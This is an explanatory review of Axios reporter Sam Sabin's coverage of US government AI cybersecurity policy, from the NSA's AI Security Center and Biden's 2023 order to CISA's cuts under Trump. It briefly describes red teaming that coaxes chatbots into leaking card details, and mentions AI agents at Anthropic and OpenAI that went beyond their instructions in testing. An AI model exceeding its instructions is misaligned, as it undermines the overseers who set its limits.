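# Sam Sabin's reporting on US government cyber policy on artificial intelligence

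## Who is Sam Sabin, and how does she cover AI and government cybersecurity?

Sam Sabin is the cybersecurity reporter at Axios, a news company that three former Politico staff started in 2016. Axios publishes short, bulleted stories, many of them as email newsletters. Its author page *Sam Sabin* lists her as the author of the weekly newsletter Future of Cybersecurity, and her *Forget the sandbox* (2026) is the 13 October edition. Much of her work follows what the federal government does about hackers and, since 2023, about artificial intelligence.

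Sabin covered technology policy before she covered cybersecurity. According to *Axios hires Politico's Sabin to cover cybersecurity* (Roush, 2022), she reported on technology for the local news site DC Inno, joined the polling and news firm Morning Consult in 2018, and began covering tech policy there in January 2019. In 2021 she moved to Politico, where she wrote the daily newsletter Morning Cyber. Axios hired her in July 2022 to relaunch Codebook, its twice-weekly cybersecurity newsletter. Future of Cybersecurity replaced Codebook on 4 March 2025.

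At Politico, Sabin wrote for paying subscribers who already followed the field, so every item had to report something new. In spring 2024 she told Dave Reddy, in the podcast *Sam Sabin, Cybersecurity Reporter at Axios*, that Axios lets her explain more, for people who find the subject difficult. In the first *Axios Future of Cybersecurity*, Sabin (2025) described her readers as executives learning to fend off hackers, federal officials trying to help them, and anyone else who is curious. By then she had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area after nearly a decade in Washington.

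In the Reddy interview, Sabin said she worries about Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure (power, water, health care and other systems whose failure would endanger the country). She said "we're really not that prepared" and gave this as a big reason she writes about it so often. She also feared that constant alarm would leave readers numb when a real attack came. These worries help explain her choice of stories, but they aren't evidence of how large the threat is.

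### The agencies in her stories

She writes most about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency. Congress created it in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, DHS is responsible for the work and acts through CISA, which coordinates voluntary partnerships with industry across 16 sectors and sometimes hands a sector to another agency. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so federal plans often depend on whether the owners choose to take part, spend money and report break-ins quickly.

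CISA has little regulatory power over private companies. It can warn a utility about a software flaw, but it usually cannot make the utility fix it. The work on AI that CISA began under Jen Easterly, its director in the Biden years, also depended on voluntary cooperation, which can weaken. Sabin wrote in her Axios newsletter of 28 October 2025 that small businesses and local utilities were losing trust in the government as CISA pulled back. After staff cuts that year, CISA was close to filling hundreds of vacancies by September 2026, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

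A rule under a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require companies in these sectors to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. It will not require them to prevent attacks. SC Media, in *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), expected the final rule that month. It slipped again, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found it still awaiting White House review on 10 November.

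The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department and is best known for spying. It also protects the networks of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and helps protect those of defense contractors. CISA and its partner agencies are responsible for civilian infrastructure.

The national cyber director runs a White House office that coordinates federal cyber policy but does not command the other agencies. Sean Cairncross, who holds the post, illustrated this role when he said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the incident reporting rules to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). His office sometimes issues joint statements with other agencies, such as one with CISA and the NSA on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

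### Three problems that share a name

Sabin covers attackers who use AI, attacks on AI systems, and defenders who use AI, sometimes in one newsletter. The three are easy to confuse, and a headline about AI and hacking may concern any of them.

Attackers mostly use AI to do old things with less labour. In her Axios newsletter of 29 July 2025, Sabin reported a finding by the security firm Picus that Global Group, a ransomware gang, was sending its victims to a chatbot to negotiate. The chatbot made threats and raised its demands, which could exceed $1 million. Sabin added that human hackers could still read the exchange and set the deadlines. She has had to revise her view of how far such tools could go quickly. In March 2025 she reported a test by the research organisation Mitre in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did very well on questions about offensive hacking, but she judged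 the real-time use of such skills "super limited — for now". By her newsletter of 19 May 2026, experts were telling her that small towns, schools and utilities lacked the staff to withstand the new systems.

Attackers who target an AI system might steal the model, manipulate it, or use it to get into whatever it connects to. In October 2026 Sabin reported that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had counted nearly 268,000 publicly reachable systems running AI-related products in July, up from about 164,000 nine months earlier. Many such tools connect to company databases and email, so an intruder who got into one might reach those too.

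Defenders use AI mainly to cope with volume. The July 2025 edition also introduced Nebulock, a start-up whose software searches a company's records for signs of intrusion and responds automatically. In her Axios newsletter of 30 June 2026, Sabin wrote that cost and changing access rules put the most advanced American models largely out of reach of smaller firms. Experts told her that these firms could still prepare for AI-driven hacking without them.

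The categories overlap. John Watters, a security industry veteran, predicted in Sabin's Axios newsletter of 9 September 2025 that attackers would soon use AI to hijack the AI systems that companies rely on. Some of her recent reporting fits none of the three categories. The lead story of *Forget the sandbox* is about AI agents that went beyond their instructions during testing at Anthropic and OpenAI, with no attacker involved. The differences matter for government policy because an office that guards AI models against theft will do little for a school facing a ransom demand.

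### How an Axios story is built

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. Most paragraphs open with a bold label, and bullet points follow. Axios HQ, a business that teaches the style to companies, defines some of the labels in *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension*: "Why it matters" gives context, "Between the lines" offers "nuanced insight and analysis", and "Yes, but" qualifies a point or adds a counterpoint. Other labels, such as "Driving the news" and "What they're saying", usually introduce events and quotations.

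The labels matter more at Axios than they would at a newspaper, because Axios publishes no opinion pages. Jim VandeHei (2025), its chief executive, defended that choice in a column on covering the Trump era, arguing that readers struggle to tell opinion from news when both come from one institution. But Axios also pledged in *Our promises to you* (2021) that every item would "inform, analyze and explain", so its analysis appears inside its news stories.

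In Sabin's work, "Why it matters" usually gives her own judgement of significance, while "Between the lines" and "Yes, but" may give her view or someone else's. If a sentence has no attribution, the judgement is Sabin's, as approved by her editors. Her lead story in the Axios Codebook of 31 October 2023 was about red teaming (having people attack a system on purpose to find its flaws). Its "Between the lines" section opens with an unattributed remark that red teams help when a problem is clearly defined, and the rest gives the views of two named researchers. In October 2026, one "Yes, but" passed on a warning from an engineer she had interviewed, while another, in the Censys item, noted a limit of the data without attribution.

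Critics think the template asks for more judgement than a reporter can supply. A former Politico editor argued in The New Republic that if every story must say why it matters and what comes next, reporters on short deadlines will fill the slots with vague claims that nobody can prove wrong. But Sabin told Reddy that the format makes her work out which details a newcomer needs, and that she no longer writes a thousand words and then cuts half of them. The format also gives reporters a regular place to say what is uncertain, which the editor does not acknowledge.

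Still, compression can make a report less accurate, as it did in the DeepSeek item. Sabin opened by saying that the model had achieved "a nearly perfect score", but under "Why it matters" she called it "the perfect score". She reported only further down that the model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. That result is impressive, but the "Why it matters" line is the least accurate of the three descriptions.

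### The NSA's AI Security Center, October 2023

An early example of this coverage is *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023), which led Sabin's Axios Codebook of 3 October 2023 and also ran on the website. It covered the announcement by General Paul Nakasone, the outgoing head of the NSA, that the agency was setting up an AI Security Center. Nakasone made the announcement at the National Press Club in Washington on Thursday 28 September.

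Sabin reports the announcement under "Driving the news". The centre would protect AI systems from hacking and theft, bring together the NSA's existing work on AI and security, and cooperate with the Defense Department, foreign partners, universities and industry. Under "Why it matters", she then writes that the centre was trying to get ahead of what American officials believed would be "a swarm of nation-state espionage" against US models. She does not name any official who believed this. In the story's two quotations from Nakasone, he says only that AI will matter more to national security and that the American lead "should not be taken for granted".

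Her outside expert is Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He was previously director of policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Allen argues that few people know how to build AI systems and fewer know how to secure them, so it makes sense to bring the government's few experts together in the new body.

Sabin's account of the announcement matches other reports. Martin Matishak, who covered the speech for the news site The Record, also noted that Nakasone did not say who would lead the centre or how large it would be. Under "Between the lines" Sabin wrote, without attribution, that much of the work would concern how intelligence agencies and defence contractors could use AI safely. The NSA's page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, supports this, giving the mission as secure AI in national security systems and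 the defence industry. Sabin did not mention that the centre would sit within the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with private companies. The Associated Press included this useful detail the same day in Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

Sabin's evidence of a threat is thin. Under "Threat level" she cites a suspected Chinese disinformation campaign that had used AI-generated images, but the centre's job is to stop adversaries from attacking AI, not from using it. The only support for a threat of attacks on AI is Allen's remark that Russia and China had shown an interest in "these competencies". Sabin added in square brackets that he meant targeting AI systems.

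She seems to have noticed the gap, because she writes in her "Yes, but" that many of the threats "have seemingly not yet materialized". The most important sentence in the story therefore comes almost at the end, well after the swarm and the "possible onslaught" of the opening line. She was right to include "seemingly", because the NSA might well have kept such attacks secret if it knew of them, so a reporter could vouch only for the absence of public cases.

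The centre has since changed its name. The federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, and the NSA has adopted the new term. The centre's place in the agency is less certain. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that one of the five mission centres would be for AI, but his sources could not say what would become of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

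### Where her information comes from

Companies give Sabin a good deal of material before they publish it, and Axios marks the resulting stories "Exclusive". The label means that Axios had the material first, not that anyone outside the company has checked it. The Censys count came this way, and the link in her item has a tracking tag containing "pr". Such material can show what a company measured, and Sabin was careful not to claim more. She reported that about 77,000 of the exposed systems were running a version of one program with a known critical flaw, but that the data could not show whether an attacker could exploit them.

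Other exclusives rest on weaker evidence. In July 2025 she published "AI tops security leaders' concerns", based on attendance records that the organisers of the RSA Conference, a large security trade event, had given her. Executives and board members had been 36% more likely than the average visitor to go to sessions on building skills, and the organisers inferred from this what was worrying them. But people choose conference sessions for many reasons, and the organisers have an interest in what the figures are taken to show.

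Officials who speak on the record give the government's position, which is not always what the government is doing. In March 2025, several outlets reported that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had been ordered to pause planning operations against Russia. Others suggested that CISA was easing off too, and CISA replied that there had been "no change in our posture". Sabin included the denial alongside the reports and did not claim to have settled the matter.

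Former officials can speak more freely, but they know less about what is happening now. For the same story, she interviewed Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, who explained that even a short pause could take months to undo because planning an attack means lurking in a target's network for a long time, and the target may rebuild it in the meantime. His account is sound evidence of how the work is done, but he was in no position to confirm the order. Allen played a similar role in the NSA story.

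Sabin also uses unnamed sources. She invites readers to send her scoops, and her newsletter of 1 April 2025 gave a contact on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In the first edition of Future of Cybersecurity, "a source familiar with the matter" supplied the names of new cyber officials at the National Security Council, and Sabin noted that Politico had reported them first. The same list from two newsrooms is stronger evidence than a list from one, and appointments are easy to check later. A report in her Axios newsletter of 10 March 2026 is harder to assess. It said that the White House was preparing an order to remove Anthropic's tools from federal agencies, "Axios has learned". Readers can't tell from that wording who the source was, what they had seen or wanted, or whether Sabin or a colleague did the reporting. The report is grounds for thinking that a plan existed that week, but such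 plans often change before a president signs anything.

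## How did she report the Biden administration's AI security programme?

President Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023. It dealt with much more than security, with principles on workers, discrimination and privacy, but its cybersecurity provisions set much of the work at CISA that Sabin covered over the next fifteen months. She began the morning after the signing with a story about the order's limits.

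### The order's cybersecurity provisions

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) placed its strictest requirements on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose AI models that could do serious harm, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require these developers to tell the government how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

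Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking.

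The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for red teaming AI. Companies therefore had to start reporting about six months before the guidelines were due. In the meantime, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including AI finding software flaws or helping with biological weapons, but the reporting section didn't require them to run such tests.

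The order required the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to tell DHS, within 90 days and every year after that, how the use of AI might expose the sector to breakdowns, physical attacks or hacking. CISA's director would look for risks that ran across sectors. DHS then had until 180 days after the signing to work NIST's existing advice on AI risk into its safety guidelines for owners and operators. Within a further 240 days, White House officials were to coordinate work towards making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory, which was potentially the most important step for an agency with little power to compel anyone. If DHS used all its time, that deadline fell in late December 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

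The order also gave the Pentagon and DHS 180 days each to complete a trial of AI tools, such as large language models, for finding and fixing flaws in important government software. The Pentagon would cover national security systems, which the NSA's new AI Security Center also helps to protect, and DHS would cover the rest.

### What red teaming leaves out

Sabin's lead story of 31 October covered the red-teaming provisions. In the website version, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, she reported that some security experts thought policymakers expected too much of red teaming. She explained that the term had once meant breaking into an employer's network, but with AI it had also come to cover any programme in which people try prompts to see what bad outputs they can get. In a White House-backed challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference that August,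 thousands of hackers had tried to make chatbots give out credit card details or instructions for stalking someone.

Two of the three critics she cited worked at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Brian Chen, its policy director, argued that red teaming had become so popular as a policy that it was "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms". He meant algorithmic impact assessments, which examine whom a system may harm, and giving the people affected a part in governing it. His colleague Ranjit Singh argued that red teams were less effective because nobody had settled what AI models should be allowed to share. He also said they could not deal with the larger questions of bias and fair use. He thought companies favoured the method partly because it was well established and easy to focus on, while money for other safety work was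 scarce.

David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who runs the security testing company ForAllSecure, made a more technical objection. His company gives him a business interest in how people test software. He wanted companies and policymakers to look at the algorithms and data inside the models instead of the outputs. This has some merit because a tester sees only the answers to the prompts he tries. But inspecting a large model's data and workings is much harder, and the story doesn't explain how Brumley would do it.

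Singh's point about bias holds up fairly well against the order. The order's definition of AI red teaming includes searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so the White House expected red teams to help there. But a team that gets one discriminatory answer out of a chatbot has not learned how often ordinary users receive such answers, or what happens to them as a result. The story would have been stronger if Sabin had quoted a defender of red teaming. She mentioned that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had just published its own approach, but she quoted nobody from it.

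She ended with the caveat that the order "does touch on broader safety and security problems", though it was unclear how the government would carry those parts out. The caveat is right but perhaps too mild, because the infrastructure assessments and the reports on the security of model weights had nothing to do with tricking chatbots. The headline on the Axios website suggests that Biden's plan left these things out. The newsletter's heading, "What relying on AI red teaming leaves out", suits the story better.

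Her summary of the reporting duty was less accurate. She wrote that certain developers would have to submit all their red-team results for government review "before releasing a new model". The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", and its reporting section did not tie them to a release or let officials delay one. Readers could easily have inferred, wrongly, that the order set up a licensing system.

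### CISA's roadmap

CISA published its plan for AI two weeks after the order. Its press release of 14 November, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), linked the plan to what Biden had asked DHS to do. Nextgov's *CISA releases roadmap to guide its AI efforts* (2023) highlighted CISA director Jen Easterly's description of AI as the "most powerful technology of our lifetimes".

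In the roadmap itself, CISA (2023) divided the work into five "lines of effort":

1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work. The agency would keep an inventory of its AI uses, build a secure testbed, and try AI tools for detecting flaws in government software.
2. Help others build and adopt AI securely. This included guidance on red teaming, and a trial of how an AI flaw would pass through the existing process for reporting vulnerabilities.
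3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, through exercises, published advice and a new group of companies and agencies called JCDC.AI.
4. Work with other federal agencies, foreign governments and the public, and write joint security guidance with them.
5. Recruit people who know AI and train existing staff, in the law and ethics as well as the technology.

The programme was based on the view that AI is software and that ordinary security practice still applies to it. Under a policy it called "secure by design", CISA wanted AI companies to take responsibility for the security of their products from the start instead of leaving customers to deal with the flaws.

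CISA admitted that it would be hard to measure whether any of this worked. For infrastructure protection, it proposed counting publications and "engagements" on AI risk. That would show how active CISA had been, but a water company could attend every event without becoming any harder to hack. The plan also mixed up two problems by listing JCDC.AI under the malicious use of AI, although JCDC.AI was to focus mainly on threats to AI systems themselves.

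JCDC.AI was part of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the CISA programme through which companies and agencies voluntarily share information about threats. Sabin covered the roadmap through JCDC.AI, reporting its first exercise in June 2024 and its playbook in January 2025.

### Four hours in Reston

On Thursday 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined incident. Sabin's newsletter, Axios' *Codebook* (2024), covered the exercise the following Tuesday, and the story also ran on Axios' website as *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

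CISA would not tell her what attack the 50 experts had simulated, which is normal for such exercises. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the JCDC, said only that the exercise explored the "threats we are seeing now" and how the two sides could share information about them. He told her that CISA came away with a better idea of whom to call at which company when something goes wrong, and that the companies learned the same about the government. Knowing whom to call can save a lot of time in the first hours of a real incident.

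CISA's press release supports her account of the length, place and attendance. It also lists participants that she left out, including the FBI, the NSA, the Justice Department and several start-ups that sell protection for AI systems. Neither Google nor Anthropic is named, but the list ends with "other leading technology firms", and both companies later worked on the playbook.

The release is full of praising quotations from companies that took part. Sabin used none of them, but both of her named sources, Romans and Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had also attended. Because the scenario was secret and there was no outside observer, readers cannot tell from either account how well the participants did. Under "Why it matters", Sabin reported the participants' view that an attack on an AI system needs "a different playbook than the typical hack". She did not explain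 what would be different, though an explanation would have helped because the roadmap had stressed how much stayed the same.

### The trial of AI tools, and a chief AI officer

Meanwhile, CISA ran the trial Biden had ordered for civilian systems. From late 2023 to early 2024, according to a CISA fact sheet, its staff examined whether flaw-detection products that use AI find more flaws than those that don't. They chose a task with a clear definition of accuracy so that they could score the products. CISA supplied the report for DHS to deliver to the White House on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. This was the last one-off task the order had given CISA, and the remaining tasks, such as the risk assessments, were annual.

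Lisa Einstein, who had led the trial, became CISA's first chief AI officer a few days later. The agency gave the news to Axios first, and *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* reported that she had also helped write the roadmap and run the exercise in Reston. Biden's order had required several agencies to appoint such an officer, but not CISA. Einstein said the agency was creating the post to "institutionalize our work". She planned to set up an office to work out how CISA and infrastructure operators could best use AI.

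Axios took the appointment as a sign of "just how seriously" senior officials regarded AI. That seems partly fair, because CISA had acted without being told to. But as CISA noted in its announcement, Einstein had been its senior adviser on AI since 2023, so the new title mostly made permanent a job she was already doing. It would have been more useful to report whether the AI tools had found more flaws than the older ones, but Axios reported only that the results had gone to the White House.

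### Two checklists and a matter of trust

The JCDC had promised its playbook by the end of 2024. It came out on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump's inauguration. CISA had shown the material to Axios in advance, and Sabin led Axios' *Codebook* (2025) with the playbook that day.

The playbook contained two checklists, one for reporting an attack in progress and one for reporting a newly found vulnerability. It also had directions for less urgent cases, such as suspicious behaviour or a public report about a new group of hackers. CISA and its partners wrote it for the technical staff who handle incidents. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, and much of the content came from feedback at two exercises. The second, which Scale AI hosted in San Francisco that autumn, simulated an AI incident aimed at the financial sector.

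Sabin explained that this should matter even to people who will never build a model, because a company that runs someone else's AI model inside its own applications can be hacked through a flaw in the model if it doesn't install the fix. Even if the model's maker is the first to learn of the flaw, a customer may be the first to see somebody exploit it. Easterly told Sabin that no "single entity" had all the information needed to manage the risks.

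Filling in either checklist was voluntary. A company that does so admits to a flaw or a break-in, possibly while it is still exposed, and may worry that competitors, customers or the press will find out. Prosecutors and the FBI had also attended the first exercise. The company bears these risks itself, while much of the benefit goes to others who hear the warning in time. To report voluntarily, it has to trust the recipients to handle the information as promised.

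Officials and executives told Sabin that the playbook came from three and a half years of building that kind of trust. Eric Wenger, a policy director at the networking company Cisco, said the exercises had let companies look officials "in the eye" and judge whether they would use the information as expected. His account helps explain why the afternoon exercise in Reston was worth holding even if participants learned nothing new from its scenario. But this trust was partly in particular people, some of whom were about to leave.

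Sabin wrote under "Reality check" that the future of CISA and the JCDC was unclear. She said that Republican leaders in the Senate, whom she didn't name, had called for CISA to be abolished, and that Easterly and other senior officials would leave on Monday, when Trump took office. Easterly replied that only a few senior people were going and that most of CISA's 3,400 employees would still be there the following week. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, said his company would keep sharing information with its partners even if the government dismantled the programme.

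Sabin was right to include both replies, but neither did much to weaken the warning. Easterly could speak for the staff only until Monday, and Levinson could speak only for Scale AI. Companies that share warnings with each other still need someone in government to receive them, add what the intelligence agencies know and pass the result on to small utilities. Sabin was also right to show that little protected the programme, despite its successful launch.

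### The last order

Two days later, on 16 January, Biden signed a second order, on cybersecurity in general. Axios' *Biden to sign executive order on AI and software security* called it a "grab bag" of projects, most of them about software suppliers and the government's own networks. On AI, the story mentioned a Pentagon programme to use advanced models for cyber defence and an Energy Department pilot on how infrastructure organisations could do the same, which was to begin later that year.

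The text in the Federal Register (2025) is narrower in that it limits the pilot to the energy sector, but it gives more detail. The pilot might test AI for detecting vulnerabilities, installing fixes automatically and spotting unusual activity. Its start date depended on the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The Energy Department would have 180 days from the end of the 2025 contest to start the pilot, so it might not have started until 2026.

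Axios left out the less eye-catching provisions. Four agencies were to prioritise funding for the large datasets needed for cyber defence research, and to prioritise research on topics such as the security of code written with AI. The Pentagon, DHS and the director of national intelligence were to include flaws in AI software in their normal vulnerability tracking, and to share the technical traces of attacks on AI systems. This last instruction was roughly the same as the playbook's request to companies two days before, but it was mandatory for the agencies. Unlike the 2023 order, the AI section put no duties on the companies that develop AI models.

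All the AI deadlines in the new order fell after Trump's inauguration, the earliest in mid-June. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, told reporters that her team had spent seven months reviewing past hacks to prepare the order. They had not discussed the order itself with the incoming administration because Trump had not yet named her replacement. Axios wrote that some of the requirements might survive because cybersecurity had bipartisan support, but it expected Trump to revoke many of Biden's orders on his first day.

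## What did she report about the changes under Trump?

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the order's reporting duties for AI developers. The administration complained in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

In June 2025 Trump amended Biden's last cybersecurity order instead of revoking it, in an order titled "Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity". He kept the sharing of information about flaws in AI software, and the Action Plan left that work with the agencies Biden had chosen.

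### A smaller CISA

On 24 July 2025, the Senate Homeland Security Committee questioned Sean Plankey, Trump's nominee to lead CISA. In a special edition sent that afternoon, *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, Sabin (2025) wrote that the agency was going through an "identity crisis". It had lost a third of its workforce, including nearly all its senior leaders, and more budget cuts were coming. If CISA began the year with the 3,400 employees that Easterly had counted, it had lost more than 1,100 of them.

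Republican senators wanted CISA's remaining staff to stop working on disinformation. Josh Hawley of Missouri urged Plankey to get the agency "out of the speech-regulation business", and Plankey agreed. He said he wanted it to focus on driving hackers out of federal networks and critical infrastructure. He also supported new money for state and local cybersecurity, and the renewal of a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share threat information with the government. When Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked whether the 2020 election had been rigged, Plankey said he had not reviewed the election's cybersecurity.

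Sabin traced the quarrel to November 2020, when Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, for calling that year's election the most secure in American history. In her "Yes, but" section, she argued that Russia, China and Iran mix disinformation with hacking, so an agency can't easily fight one and ignore the other. This is a fair objection to the senators' separation of the two, but it doesn't settle which agency should do the work.

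Sabin did not mention AI, although the White House had published its Action Plan the day before. She noted that Plankey, who shared the hearing with three nominees for unrelated jobs, had little time for detail. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was blocking a quick vote until CISA released a report on phone companies' poor security. Plankey withdrew in April 2026.

The cuts had practical effects well before then. In her Axios newsletter of 28 October 2025, Sabin listed what small organisations stood to lose, including free help after an attack and advice on which threats to tackle first. Matthew Warner, who runs the security firm Blumira, recalled that CISA had once alerted organisations exposed to a software flaw hours before a ransomware gang began to target them. The 2015 law had also lapsed that month, so small utilities that had no lawyers had to work out for themselves what they could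 safely share.

Several of her sources sold security products, but they admitted that CISA's outreach to small organisations was unfinished before the cuts. Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, said the agency was still supporting small businesses and blamed Democrats for the government shutdown then under way. A year later, in her Axios newsletter of 3 November 2026, Sabin reported that state officials had largely taken over securing the midterm elections.

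### One line on the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan's main proposal for infrastructure was an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Several industries already have such centres, which companies use to warn each other about threats. The new one would cover threats to the security of AI across all critical infrastructure sectors. DHS would lead it with the national cyber director's office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

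DHS would also write guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and federal agencies would share the flaws they knew of with companies. The plan called for "secure-by-design" AI in safety-critical uses, a phrase from CISA's programme under Easterly. The cybersecurity sections mention CISA by name only once, in a proposal to revise its incident response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers.

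Much of this resembled the work CISA had been doing under Biden. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* noted the resemblance on secure design and said the plan proposed no new spending. Infrastructure owners "with limited financial resources" were supposed to adopt AI defences, but the plan did not explain how they would pay for them. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, asked why the plan had no separate pillar for security. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, praised the plan's approach, which was to look for where the government could help and otherwise not interfere.

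Sabin gave the plan one line in her Axios newsletter of 29 July 2025, saying it was more about speeding up innovation than about model safety, the environment or lost jobs, and linking to another Axios story. She did not mention the AI-ISAC or any other cybersecurity provision. Her lead story that day was more urgent. Hackers had broken into more than 400 systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and the victims included several federal agencies. Still, a cybersecurity newsletter was the natural place to explain the plan's cybersecurity provisions.

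### Who had access to Mythos

In April 2026 the most advanced hacking tool available to defenders was Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was holding back from general release because of the harm it could do if misused. In her lead story for Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) on 14 April, Sabin argued that the model could greatly help water systems and gas suppliers, which struggle to keep their software up to date. She said in the headline that funding cuts and political battles were muddying Trump's response.

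Sabin reported in her Axios newsletter on 21 April that CISA was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to the model. An Anthropic official had said earlier that the company briefed CISA and the Commerce Department before the release. Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that by 28 April the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA still did not. The White House was negotiating for wider access while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

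Neither item explains why CISA was left out. Anthropic may not have offered it the model, CISA may not have asked, or the White House may have had other priorities. Only the last two would be the government's fault. Whatever the reason, CISA had to advise hospitals and water companies without the model that the NSA was already using.

The 28 April edition also quoted General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the NSA, who asked whether the national cyber director's office and "what is left at CISA" could produce a plan that Congress would fund. Sabin opened the edition by asking CISA employees to contact her in confidence, because Axios was preparing stories about the agency's internal workings.

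### The May story about CISA

Axios published *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* in late May, and Sabin ran a shorter version in her newsletter on 2 June. Axios concluded that CISA was "at its weakest just when it's needed most".

CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Its first chief AI officer had left that year, and nobody had replaced her. In his next budget, Trump proposed cutting as much as $707 million from the agency and another quarter of its staff, or up to 766 full-time employees.

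The staffing figures are not quite consistent. If CISA lost a third of its 3,400 employees, about 2,270 remained, and 766 would be a third of them, not a quarter. A quarter would imply a total of about 3,060. The budget figures were probably for funded posts, many of them already empty, in which case fewer people would have lost their jobs than the story suggests. The cut was also only a proposal, as the story makes clear.

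The evidence that the White House had sidelined CISA comes mostly from unnamed sources. Two told Axios that the agency had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos. One of them said that Nick Andersen, its acting director, had joined early White House calls about the model but had little influence. A third source, from industry, described CISA as "at the table, not in the game", and another industry source said companies no longer knew whom to share threat information with. That last complaint is serious because the JCDC's work under Biden had depended on those contacts.

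The named critics' credibility was easier to judge, but they were further from events. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise the White House as it once had. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, thought the agency should be helping to write the plan instead of waiting for orders. Both know CISA's earlier role, but neither spoke as a participant in the Mythos talks. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of "starving" the agency and had an obvious political interest in doing so.

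The story is weakest on motive. A source familiar with Trump's thinking said he associates CISA with Krebs and the 2020 election, not with power plants. The story states as fact that this frustration "translated into" the cuts. Trump certainly had a grievance against Krebs, whom he had fired and whom his Justice Department was investigating. But the administration was cutting staff across much of the government in 2025, and one anonymous source cannot show how much of CISA's loss was due to Krebs.

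Axios also included evidence on the other side. Andersen had told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs, which Axios called a possible U-turn. A draft of Trump's upcoming AI order gave CISA a coordinating role in dealing with vulnerabilities. And some experts had doubted that CISA was much good at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts. The last point may be the most serious, because if CISA achieved little before the cuts, they did less damage. Axios gave it one sentence and named none of the experts. CISA did not respond to requests for comment.

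Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter (2026) changed the headline to "Top cyber agency hobbled just as AI learned to hack". It sounds more neutral without Trump's name, but it also leaves out who was responsible for the cuts. The newsletter's text was more one-sided, because it kept the anonymous complaints but dropped the hiring plans, the draft order, the doubts about CISA's earlier record, the budget figures and every named critic. Subscribers who read only the email therefore had little to weigh the complaints against.

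### Trump's June order and Gold Eagle

Trump signed the AI security order on 2 June, the day that newsletter went out, after calling off a signing in May. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using classified tests and consulting CISA and others.

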